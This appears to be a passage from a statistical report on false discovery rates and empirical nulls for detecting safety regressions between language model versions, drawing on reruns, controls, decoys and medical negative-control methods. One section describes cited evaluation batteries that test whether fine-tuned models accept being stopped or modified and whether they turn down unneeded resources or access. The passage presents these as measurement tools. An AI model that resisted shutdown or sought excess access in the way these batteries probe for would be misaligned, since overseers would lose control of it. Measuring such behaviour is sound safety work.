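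In a simulation, the true effects were concentrated near zero but none was exactly zero, so the probability of an exact null was zero for every case. Three widely used packages, including locfdr, all gave fdr estimates far from zero. The estimates instead closely followed the probability of an inactive effect.

When active effects are rare, the fdr at a given z-score is roughly the probability that the true effect is smaller than some threshold. For z-scores between 2 and 6, that threshold is typically between a third and a half of a standard error. An fdr of 0.1 then means there is about a 10% chance that the true change is below that threshold, and so negligible. This makes the fdr more useful to a developer, who has little reason to care whether a change is exactly zero. Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the probability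 that an effect is exactly zero, because the data cannot distinguish a zero effect from a very small one.

They leave open whether the fdr has a similar interpretation under an empirical null. A result from Efron gives part of the answer. If every z-score is a true effect plus standard normal noise, central matching at z = 0 gives

σ0 = 1/√(1 − V)

where V is the variance of the true effects among cases with a z-score of zero. When those cases have no real effects, V is zero and σ0 is 1. Small real effects raise V and widen the null, so the fitted null counts them as ordinary variation.

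## Measuring the null with reruns and controls

A wide central peak can come from a biased judge or from small real changes in many categories, and the histogram alone can't show which. The developer can get a second estimate of the null from null comparisons, where the true difference is known to be zero. Any spread in their results must be error.

The simplest null comparison runs the baseline model twice. The developer collects a fresh response to every prompt, treats this second run as if it came from a new model, and computes d_i, s_i and z_i exactly as in the real comparison. Every category is null, so δ0 is the mean of the N z-scores and σ0 is their standard deviation. The developer does not need to fit a curve, choose a central interval or make the zero assumption. With 300 categories, the chance errors are about 0.06 for δ0 and 0.04 for σ0, compared with at least 0.07 for both when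 the developer estimates them from the centre of the histogram.

The null comparison shouldn't reuse the baseline responses from the real comparison. If the baseline happened to do well in one category, both differences would be too high there. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran into this problem when comparing several sped-up versions of a model with the original. About half the variance in each version's score was common to all of them with one baseline response per prompt, but only 12% was with two.

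### A ladder of controls

Rerunning one model leaves out many errors that affect a comparison of two models. Developers can include these errors by changing more between the two sides of the comparison.

| Control | Errors it includes | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same responses | Randomness in the judge's verdicts | Randomness in the responses, and all consistent errors |
| Resample the same model | Randomness in verdicts and responses | Serving differences, and judge bias that depends on the model |
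| Resample on another server | The above, plus differences in hardware and software | Judge bias that depends on the model |
| Score both models with another judge | Bias specific to one judge | Bias that the judges share |
| Retrain with a new seed | Randomness in training, and the judge's reaction to the resulting changes in style | Changes in style that come from new data or methods |

Changing the judge requires a different calculation from the other controls. If two judges score identical responses, the gap between their scores shows how much stricter one of them is, and most of that strictness would cancel between two models. The useful quantity is how far the difference between the models moves. Let d_i^A and d_i^B be the difference in category i according to judges A and B. If the two judges' category-level errors are independent and equally large, the part of τ that depends on the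 judge is roughly

τ_J = SD(d_i^A − d_i^B) / √2

after the analyst subtracts the sampling error from the variance of d_i^A − d_i^B. This estimate is too low if the judges share biases, as Kohli's nine judges did.

Some evidence suggests that judges matter less for differences between models than for absolute scores. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations where one language model, the auditor, played the user and another judged the transcript. Capable judges disagreed mostly about the absolute level of safety, while the choice of auditor changed how the models compared. They didn't measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels when scores are subtracted, so the result gives no value for τ_J.

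Kaplan's results illustrate both possibilities. Claude Opus 5 rated responses 0.36 points lower than the main judge on a seven-point scale. An offset like that doesn't affect comparisons between versions if it is the same for every version. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the main judge almost exactly on average, but its ratings of particular versions were up to 0.2 points higher or lower. The largest of these differences exceed the margin of error of about 0.1 points on each comparison, though they may be partly due to chance because Gemini rated only 226 responses.

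### Null tests on two open models

Kaplan's later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), applied most of these controls to safety-relevant behaviour. It tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

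Three batteries of questions measured the effects. The self-interest battery tests whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both of these have 30 questions in six wordings. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply as aligned or not.

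Each of 40 configurations (a model version with particular settings) answered every question twice. Kaplan paired the replies by wording and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between the two runs by resampling whole questions 10,000 times, which kept the six wordings of each question together. If the intervals are correct, about 2 of the 40 in each category should exclude zero by chance. Two did on self-interest, one on oversight, and none on harmful requests.

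This is a good result, but counting intervals is a weak test of the null's width. If σ0 had been 1.2, about 4 in 40 intervals would have excluded zero on average, and the chance of seeing 2 or fewer would still have been about one in five. A developer with 300 categories can make better use of the data by estimating σ0 directly.

Kaplan also separated the sources of noise. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Across six comparisons on the self-interest battery, the classifier caused 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness caused 73% to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier. These figures cover only the classifier's random errors, because rescoring can't reveal a mistake that the classifier makes every time it sees a certain kind of reply.

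The batteries could detect only fairly large changes. Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift, the change that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. In comparisons that showed little or no change, it ranged from 2.5 to 11 points for self-interest and from 5 to 11 for oversight. For the 35 harmful requests, it ranged from 11 to 23 points, even though that battery has nearly twice as many prompts as an average AIR-Bench category.

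Changing the server shifted the readings more than rerunning the model did. Readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. In one null comparison, it appeared 2.8 points less aligned on a later instance, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, for example because the model had misunderstood the question. The classifier had to label these replies one way or the other, so its handling of them may have produced much of the gap. An analyst who had run the old and new models on different servers could easily have reported such a gap as a real change.

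Kaplan's earlier paper includes a control for the serving software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the standard acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as the full model's, so any measured difference indicates a fault in the experiment. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding errors caused the software to reject about 0.7% of drafted tokens even when the full model was its own drafter. On Llama, the control showed a difference of −0.14 on the seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01.

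### Retraining as a control

A new training seed changes the order of the data or other random choices but not the data itself. The two resulting models differ, so the true difference is zero only in the looser sense that both came from the same training recipe. With this null, a developer ignores any change that retraining alone could have produced.

Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a second seed. Qwen's self-interest score fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points with the two seeds when 75% of the training answers were harmful, and by 12.1 and 12.4 points when all were harmful, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. Llama's score fell by 30.6 and 25.3 points when all were harmful. Kaplan found that each pair agreed within its intervals, but three pairs are too few to estimate the spread between seeds. Wang's larger set of seed pairs, described earlier, gave mixed results.

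Variation between seeds was clearer inside the models. Kaplan measured how far each fine-tune moved the model's internal activations along directions associated with traits such as honesty. Resampling the test prompts changed these measurements by only 1% to 3%, but a new seed changed some of them by about 20% of the full shift, so error bars based on the prompts alone were far too narrow. Safety scores may not vary this much between seeds, but a precise measurement of one training run can be a poor guide to the next.

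Kaplan's fine-tunes on correct medical advice are another kind of control, since they repeat the whole training process without the harmful content. After this training, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan therefore measured the effect of harmful advice against these versions rather than the original models, which is the right baseline for that question. A release decision would require a different null, because a 31-point fall in refusals matters whatever caused it.

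Few developers can afford to repeat the full training of a large model. Repeating only the last stage of fine-tuning is cheaper, but it leaves out any variation from the earlier stages.

### Clean reruns and retrained models

Kaplan correctly argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. Kaplan also argues that the null test shows this directly, but the test can't show that the biases are the same for a retrained model. In a rerun, both sets of responses come from one model. The expected difference between them is therefore zero for any judge, however biased, as Kaplan notes in an earlier paper.

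Suppose a judge mistakes the new model's detailed refusals for harmful help in some categories, so τ is 2 points. In a rerun of the baseline, neither side has the new style, so the category-level error u_i is zero everywhere. The rerun gives a σ0 of about 1 even if the real comparison has a σ0 of 1.5. Rerunning the new model doesn't help either, because then both sides have the new style.

Reruns can also miss the error of treating reworded prompts as independent. When a model is compared with itself, the expected difference is zero on every prompt and the random errors on four rewordings of one scenario are independent, so the ordinary paired standard error is correct. In a real comparison, scores on the four rewordings tend to rise or fall together, and the same formula gives a standard error that is too small. An analyst who forgot to cluster by scenario would pass the rerun test and still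 flag too many categories.

Kaplan's figures fit this explanation. Correlation between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by 0.9 when Qwen's self-interest score had barely moved, and by 3.0 when it had fallen by 43 points. Kaplan resamples whole questions, so the intervals account for this correlation.

Reruns are still worth doing because they require few resources and can reveal errors. A σ0 well below 1 suggests that s_i is too large, perhaps because the analyst used the unpaired formula, while one well above 1 suggests a software fault or an unstable server. A σ0 close to 1 rules out these problems but doesn't validate the null for a retrained model.

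### Permutation nulls

Permutation tests, described earlier, produce null comparisons without any new responses. Swapping the two models' labels on a prompt reverses the sign of D_j, so the variance of d over all possible swaps is

Σ D_j² / n²

In the earlier example, the two models received different labels on 18 of 200 prompts. The permutation standard deviation is √18/200, or 0.0212, and the paired standard error was 0.0210. The permutation null therefore matches the theoretical null almost exactly, and it would do so whatever caused the 18 disagreements.

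This is why permutation doesn't account for judge bias or hidden covariates. If the judge had misread all 14 new failures because of their style, random swaps would divide them about evenly between the two models. The null distribution would then be centered near zero, even though the observed difference still included the bias.

The permutation test formally requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels would not change the distribution of the data if there were no real effect. Differences in style and prompt families both violate this requirement, but analysts can account for prompt families by swapping the labels on all versions of a scenario together. In the example, this raises the permutation standard deviation to 0.028, close to the clustered standard error of 0.027.

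### Shuffled decoys

A related method shuffles the properties of the prompts instead of the models' labels. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure, JANUS, for finding where a single model makes more errors, for example on long inputs. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties and computes the lift for each, which is the error rate on examples with the property minus the error rate on the rest. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no values across the examples. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so its lift shows what chance can produce.

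Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys. For a threshold t, let R(t) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least t in either direction, and D(t) the number of decoys that reach it. The estimated false discovery proportion is

(L/K) × D(t) / R(t)

This ratio is the tail-area rate with p0 set to 1, except that the expected number of null findings comes from decoys instead of a normal curve. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which the ratio is at most 0.10. Each property that passes must then show a lift of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on held-out examples.

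Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them related to long chains. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg with permutation p-values and the same 10% target gave the same results on all three datasets.

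The two methods differed more when the data contained no real associations. The researchers created this condition by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, and counted how often each method made at least one false discovery.

| Dataset | JANUS, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
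| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The main problem on LongBench v2 was probably that there were too few decoys, only 100 for 41 real properties. The strongest property passes if no decoy has a larger lift. If all 141 lifts were independent and due to chance, the largest would belong to a real property 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. Correlation between the properties makes the actual figure somewhat lower. In a separate set of replays, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced false discoveries from 22.6% to 9.8%. Shuffling takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to use only 100.

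JANUS also had low power, with only 55 to 80 examples for discovery. In simulations, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Confirming a difference 80% of the time required a gap of about 36 points in two of the simulated settings and 46 points in the third. Its empty lists for the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern.

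A safety developer could build similar decoys by shuffling prompts among the 300 categories. Each decoy would contain prompts from many real categories, so category-level errors would mostly average out. The decoys would have a standard deviation close to 1 even if the judge was badly biased in some categories. Comparing them with the real categories would show that something varies by category, but not whether it was the judge or the model.

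### Negative controls in medicine

Medical researchers have developed a control that does include this sort of bias. Observational studies of drug safety compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, without assigning them at random. The groups often differ in age or illness, and the usual standard errors don't include the resulting bias.

In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) measured the bias with negative controls, in this case drugs with no known link to the outcome. They reproduced three published study designs, one on liver injury and two on bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and applied each to the control drugs. About 5% of the controls should have been significant at the 5% level.

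| Study design | Significant controls before calibration | Significant controls after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort (liver injury) | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Case–control (bleeding) | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled case series (bleeding) | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

Their calibration treats each control's bias as a draw from a normal distribution. If y_i is the logarithm of the estimated risk ratio (or odds ratio) for control i, and s_i is its standard error, then

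y_i ~ N(μ, τ² + s_i²)

where μ is the average bias and τ is its standard deviation across controls. The analyst estimates both by maximum likelihood, then tests a new estimate y with standard error s by computing

z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

For the case–control design, μ was 0.90 and τ was 0.35, so a typical harmless drug seemed to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. The antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2, and calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. In the cohort study, where the average bias was close to zero, the tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 and remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

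Schuemie and colleagues checked the method by leaving out each control in turn and calibrating it with the others, which produced the numbers in the last column. They fitted the null to the estimates rather than to z-scores, which Efron uses, because bias doesn't shrink as a study grows. With a null fitted to z-scores, a very common drug could therefore look significant with a risk ratio barely above 1, even when the study design was clearly biased.

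The closest equivalent in safety testing would be a set of harmless prompts that resemble the risky ones in subject and wording. Both models answer them, and almost every "unsafe" label is a judge error. Any difference between the models' unsafe rates on these prompts measures the difference in the judge's false-positive rate, α, including any effect of the new model's style. A developer could group the prompts by topic and estimate μ and τ from the differences, as in the drug studies. This control would still not detect changes in β, the rate at which the judge labels unsafe responses as safe. It might also understate the bias if harmless prompts rarely produce the long refusals that the judge tends to mislabel.

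### Objections to negative controls

Negative controls help only if their bias resembles the bias in the comparison of interest. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that a completely random variable, such as the last digit of a person's zip code, would make a poor control because its bias would be zero. The same objection applies to permutation nulls and to reruns of a single model.

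Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) made this their main criticism in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. They simulated controls with a strong bias (an average odds ratio of 3) and comparisons of interest with very little. Calibration failed in this case because it corrected for a bias that the comparisons mostly didn't have. A newly marketed drug might differ from older control drugs in this way, since doctors prescribe it to different patients.

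Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that the simulation was unrealistic. They argued that real controls varied much more than the simulated ones, and that any researcher who saw an odds ratio of 3 for nearly every harmless drug would abandon the design. They conceded that leaving out one control at a time shows only that the controls resemble one another, and that they had no evidence about comparisons outside the set. Safety testing has the same gap, because a new model can have a style that none of the controls share, much as a new drug can have patients unlike those of any older drug.

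Later simulations show how much the choice of controls matters. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) simulated data with an unmeasured confounder, a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome. Before calibration, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to between 79% and 91% when the confounder also affected the controls, but only to 36% when it didn't. Controls without the bias barely widened the intervals, and a clean rerun would likewise leave a safety developer's null almost unchanged.

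Calibration also hides real effects. In an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers, Schuemie and colleagues found that no odds ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however many patients the study had. They attribute this to the study design rather than to calibration. When they matched patients on their characteristics, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. For a safety developer, this is another reason to fix a known judge problem before widening the null to allow for it.

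Negative controls are assumed to reflect the bias of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as crucial but impossible to verify, and cites a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why their controls should share that bias. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) addresses another problem, which is that some controls may not be null. In safety testing, for example, some supposedly harmless prompts may have unsafe answers.

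### Comparing the two estimates of σ0

The control-based estimate includes only the errors in the controls, while the central estimate includes every error in the real comparison as well as small real changes. The gap between them is therefore informative. If all categories have the same standard error s, the spread that the controls don't explain is, in rate units,

s × √(σ0,central² − σ0,control²)

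In the constructed example, s was 1.54 points and the null standard deviation was 1.5. Suppose that rerunning the baseline gives a standard deviation of 1.02 and retraining with a new seed gives 1.30. The unexplained spread is then 1.7 points compared with the rerun and 1.15 points compared with the new seed, so retraining alone would account for roughly half of the extra variance.

With 300 categories, the central estimate in this example has a chance error of about 0.10 and the rerun estimate about 0.04, so a gap of less than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. If the control-based value is clearly higher, the controls probably include a source of error that the real comparison lacks, such as a change of server.

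A large gap could mean that the new model changed a little in many categories, or that the real comparison contains an error the controls lack, most likely from a judge that reacts to the new model's style. The choice of σ0 affects the results. For a category with a z-score of 4, a rise of 6.2 points, and with δ0 kept at 0.4 and p0 at 0.94, the fdr is 0.03 with the rerun's σ0, 0.23 with the new seed's and 0.52 with the central estimate. A developer who relied on the rerun would be almost certain that the category had regressed, while under the central estimate there are about even odds that the rise is part of the general spread.

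Bickel, in *Estimating the null distribution for conditional inference and genome-scale screening*, sensibly suggests using an estimated null if it tends to be closer to the true null than the assumed null is. The null estimated from the rerun fails this test if the judge is biased, and the central null fails it if many categories really changed and the developer wants to count those changes.

The most direct measurement for narrowing down the explanation is to have people label a random sample of responses from both models in categories near the centre of the histogram. If the differences between categories persist under these trusted labels, they are real; otherwise, the judge caused them.

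A less demanding check uses two judges. The developer sends half of each category's prompts to one judge and half to the other, keeping reworded versions of a prompt together and giving both models' responses to the same judge. Sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance across categories between the model differences in each half estimates the variance due to real changes and to biases the judges share. A covariance near zero would suggest that the extra variance comes from biases specific to each judge. The developer should leave out the few categories with very large changes because they would dominate the result. In the constructed example, the extra variance is about 3 squared points, and the covariance would have a standard error of nearly 0.5. That is precise enough to tell whether most of the extra variance depends on the judge, but not to determine the exact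 share.

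## Rare failures, unequal category sizes and correlated categories

The methods described so far mostly use one normal curve for all unchanged categories, whether a developer estimates the null from the central z-scores or from controls. This works best when every category has the same number of prompts, plenty of failures and results that are uncorrelated with those of other categories, but few sets of safety categories meet these conditions.

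### Categories with few failures

Suppose each category has 20 prompts, slightly more than the AIR-Bench average, and both models are unsafe 5% of the time. Each model then has no failures in 36% of categories (0.95²⁰). If the models fail independently, neither has a failure in about 13% of categories, or 39 out of 300. The real share would be higher, because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

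In those categories the difference and its paired standard error are both zero, so the z-score is undefined. If it is recorded as zero, these categories get the same z-score as the others where both models had the same number of failures, and together they make up 31% of unchanged categories. In another 29%, the models disagree on exactly one prompt, so the paired formula gives a z-score of exactly 1 or −1, however many prompts the category has. So 60% of the z-scores take only three values (−1, 0 and 1), and a curve fitted to their histogram depends heavily on the bin edges.

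The tails are wrong too. If the new model has five failures in such a category and the baseline has none, the paired z-score is 2.52, with a two-sided p-value of 0.012. The exact McNemar test treats the five disagreements as coin tosses that all landed the same way, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. To pass a Bonferroni correction over 300 categories, a category needs at least 14 disagreements, even if they all go in the same direction.

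Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the normal approximation does in small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. These intervals had zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong. In paired comparisons of two models, all the non-Bayesian methods they tested fell well short of their nominal coverage in small samples. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so safety data, with failure rates near zero, are probably a harder case.

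For a single model, they suggest starting from a uniform prior on the failure rate. After x failures in n prompts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. For no failures in 20 prompts, this gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 16%. For two models, drawing from both posteriors gives the probability that one has the higher rate, which is about 99% in the example of five failures against none. This probability differs from 1 − fdr because the prior assigns zero probability to equal rates and the calculation ignores the other 299 categories.

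### Mid-p and randomized z-scores

To keep the two-groups model, an analyst can turn exact p-values into z-scores with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where p is one-sided. The difficulty is that exact p-values from small counts can take only a few values. Let T be the number of disagreements that are regressions, and t its observed value. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, write the main options as one formula:

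p = Pr(T > t) + u × Pr(T = t)

Setting u to 1 gives the ordinary p-value, and setting it to 1/2 gives the mid-p-value. Drawing u at random between 0 and 1 gives a randomized p-value.

| Disagreements | Ordinary p (z) | Mid-p (z) | Range of randomized p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (−∞) | 0.5 (0) | 0 to 1 |
| One, a regression | 0.5 (0) | 0.25 (0.67) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Five, four of them regressions | 0.19 (0.89) | 0.11 (1.23) | 0.03 to 0.19 |
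| Five, all regressions | 0.031 (1.86) | 0.016 (2.15) | 0 to 0.031 |

Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for a histogram because a category with no evidence gets a z-score of minus infinity. Mid-p z-scores are centred on zero but vary too little. In the example with 20 prompts and a 5% unsafe rate, their standard deviation in unchanged categories is only 0.74 from chance alone. A category-level judge error that widened their spread by a third would raise the standard deviation to about 1, and the histogram would look normal despite the error.

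Randomized p-values don't have this problem. When each disagreement is a fair coin toss, these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the z-scores are exactly standard normal, so a central standard deviation above 1 suggests real excess spread. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) uses randomized p-values to estimate p0, but gives no theoretical results on how well the estimate performs.

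Randomizing the scores adds noise. A category with no disagreements gets a z-score determined entirely by chance, and two analysts with the same data can flag different categories. A developer could limit the effect of this noise by using randomized scores only to fit the null, repeating the random draw many times, and basing decisions about individual categories on mid-p-values.

Habiger and Rudra also show how to randomize less. When four of five disagreements are regressions, the exception can be any of the five, which gives five possible outcomes. The usual test treats these outcomes as tied and, at a one-sided level of 0.10, rejects the null in each with probability 0.44. If the analyst ranks the outcomes in advance, the test can always reject in two, never reject in two others, and randomize only in the fifth. The error rate and power stay the same. A safety developer could rank the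 outcomes by the seriousness of the prompts, as long as they fix the ranking before anyone sees the results.

The choice of p-value can substantially change the number of rejections. In a gene study in *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014), mid-p-values led to 153 more rejections than ordinary p-values. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) points out that Benjamini–Hochberg always flags at least as many cases with mid-p-values as with ordinary p-values, because mid-p-values are smaller.

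None of these conversions adds evidence. If the developer can't collect more prompts, they can pool categories. Merging ten categories of 20 prompts gives one category of 200, where z-scores are much more reliable. But a 20-point rise in only one of the ten becomes a 2-point rise in the merged category, which is too small to detect. Pooling also turns 300 categories into 30, which is too few to estimate a null.

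### Nulls for counts

Analysts can also fit the null directly to the counts, without converting them to z-scores. *Empirical Null and False Discovery Rate Inference for Exponential Families* (Schwartzman, 2008) extends Efron's central matching to a large class of distributions that includes the binomial, Poisson and chi-squared. For all of these, the log density is linear in the unknown parameters, apart from a known term, so the analyst can fit the null by Poisson regression to the part of the histogram around its peak. Binning makes the result slightly approximate for continuous data, but with counts each possible value is its own bin, so the formula is exact.

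Applied to a safety evaluation, the method could take all categories with k disagreements and model how many of them have t regressions:

log(expected number of categories) = C + log(k choose t) + η·t

Here C is a constant that also yields p0, and η equals log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the chance that a disagreement in an unchanged category is a regression. The theoretical null sets π to 0.5. If the judge marks down the new model's style, the fit might give 0.55, and the developer would compare each category with 0.55.

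Fitting this null can shift its mean but can't adjust its spread independently, because a binomial distribution has no separate parameter for spread. It therefore corrects for a judge's average offset, but not for offsets that vary by category. Schwartzman also found that fdr estimates tend to be too low in the far tail, where there are few observations, so the lowest fdr values in a report may be the least reliable.

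In *Empirical Null Estimation using Discrete Mixture Distributions*, Gauran, Park and colleagues (2016) looked for protein positions with unusually many cancer mutations, when most positions had none. Their null is a Poisson distribution with two more parameters, one for surplus zeros and one for extra spread. Instead of the zero assumption, they assume that every count up to some cutoff comes from the null. Choosing the cutoff involves the same trade-off as choosing Efron's central interval, and a cutoff that is too low usually produces too many findings.

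If a developer uses this method on the number of prompts in each category where only the new model was unsafe, a category in which both models are erratic could look like a regression. This is because the count ignores prompts where only the baseline was unsafe.

### Categories of different sizes

Even with plenty of failures, one null can't fit categories of very different sizes. The variance of an unchanged category's z-score is 1 + τ²/s_i², which rises with category size because s_i shrinks. For example, suppose 300 unchanged categories have a 5% unsafe rate and a τ of 1.7 points, and that 100 of them have 100 prompts each, 100 have 400 and 100 have 1,600. Fitting a normal null by maximum likelihood to the z-scores between −2 and 2 would give a common σ0 of about 1.43.

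| Prompts | s (points) | True σ0 | False flags per 100, theoretical null | False flags per 100, common σ0 | False flags per 100, own σ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.14 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 2.42 | 42 | 25 | 5 |

The common null removes more than half of the false flags, but most of the remaining ones are in the largest categories. In the smallest categories the test is now too strict.

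A common null can also rank real changes in the wrong order. Suppose the unsafe rate rises by 10 points in a category of 100 prompts and by 4 points in one of 1,600. If s stays at the values in the table, the z-scores are 3.2 and 5.2, so a common null makes the smaller rise look far more convincing. Dividing each z-score by its category's own σ0 gives 2.8 and 2.1, which reverses the order.

Efron notes that a false discovery rate requires only the average null density to be right, not the density for each case. The average is enough to estimate how many findings on a list are false, but not the probability that a particular category has changed, because the same fdr would be too high for small categories and too low for large ones.

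Health-care statisticians have studied this problem because American regulators penalise hospitals and clinics for poor results. In *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, Xia, He and colleagues (2019) analysed deaths at 6,363 dialysis facilities. Each facility's z-score compared its deaths with the number expected from its patients' characteristics. They used mid-p-values because some facilities had only three expected deaths. The central standard deviation of the z-scores was 1.23 for the smallest third of facilities, 1.40 for the middle third and 1.61 for the largest. A one-sided 5% test with the theoretical null flagged 10.9%, 11.4% and 14.0% of these groups, respectively.

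Their simplest remedy is to fit a separate null to each size group. The group boundaries are arbitrary, so two facilities with nearly equal sizes and z-scores can get different verdicts. They therefore also fitted the null's mean and variance as smooth functions of size, which brought the flagging rates to 6.6%, 5.1% and 5.8%. They suggest using groups of 50 to 300 facilities for this fit. An evaluation with 300 categories would have at most six groups, and the estimates in each would be rather imprecise.

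With so few categories, it is better to estimate a single τ for all of them. In an unchanged category,

d_i ~ N(μ, s_i² + τ²)

where μ is the average offset. Schuemie and colleagues fitted the same model to their control drugs, all of them null by assumption. Fitting it to the real comparison requires some protection against real changes. Hartman, Messana and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation*, provide this with a version of truncated maximum likelihood in which the central interval is wider for units with wider nulls. In the notation of this report, with μ added, the likelihood is

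L = Π (inside) p0·φ(d_i; μ, s_i² + τ²) × Π (outside) (1 − p0·Q_i)

The first product covers categories whose differences fall in their own central intervals, and the second covers the rest. Here φ is the normal density with the given mean and variance, and Q_i is the probability that category i would fall in its interval if it were null. After estimating μ and τ, the analyst rescales each difference as in the drug studies, so that the scores have a standard normal null distribution whatever the category's size.

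Hartman and colleagues studied 212 kidney transplant centres, which is fewer than the number of categories in many evaluations. A 5% test with the theoretical null flagged two thirds of the centres on the rate at which patients received transplants. On a composite of four measures, the theoretical null flagged 54% of centres as unusually good or bad, while their method flagged 13%.

A simpler estimate of τ² is the average of (d_i − μ)² − s_i² over all categories. Using this estimate flagged only 8% of the centres, because centres with extreme results inflated it. In simulations where 10% of the centres were truly unusual, the simple estimate lost much of its power, while the truncated likelihood lost almost none. In the earlier constructed example, the 18 real regressions would raise the simple estimate of τ from 1.7 points to 2.4.

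When failures are rare, a category can have a very small s_i just because, by chance, few failures occurred, so it is safer to compute s_i from a rate pooled over similar categories. τ is also unlikely to be the same at every unsafe rate, because a judge that shifts a 5% rate by 1.7 points can't lower a 1% rate by as much. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hartman and colleagues put the excess spread on the log-odds scale. A constant spread on that scale makes τ, in rate units, proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe rate. A τ of 1.7 points at a 5% unsafe rate then becomes about 0.35 points at 1% and 5.7 points at 20%.

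Treating all of τ as noise may be too generous to the new model. Xia and colleagues faced the same question, since clinics differ partly in quality of care and partly in things they can't control. They let the analyst choose the share λ of the excess variance to excuse, which changes the null variance from σ0² to

1 − λ + λσ0²

With σ0 at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, the null standard deviation falls to 1.27. Xia and colleagues say that λ can't be estimated from the data, so experts have to supply it. Safety developers, however, can use a second judge or a sample of human labels to estimate how much of the excess comes from the judge.

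### Better estimates for small categories

The same variances can improve the estimate of each category's rate. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated language models' accuracy on narrow topics within larger benchmarks. Their empirical Bayes estimator combines a topic's observed accuracy Z with a prediction f from a regression on all topics:

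estimate = [σ²/(σ² + A)] × f + [A/(σ² + A)] × Z

Here σ² is the sampling variance of Z, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around the regression's predictions. A topic with few questions has a large σ², so its estimate depends mostly on the prediction.

They drew small samples from benchmarks with between 40 and more than 200 topics, a thousand times each, and treated the full data as the truth. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the observed accuracy and 20% lower than the regression. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, and most of them had at least 90% coverage. The combined estimate helped little when topics were large. On one set of text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, the observed accuracy had the smaller error.

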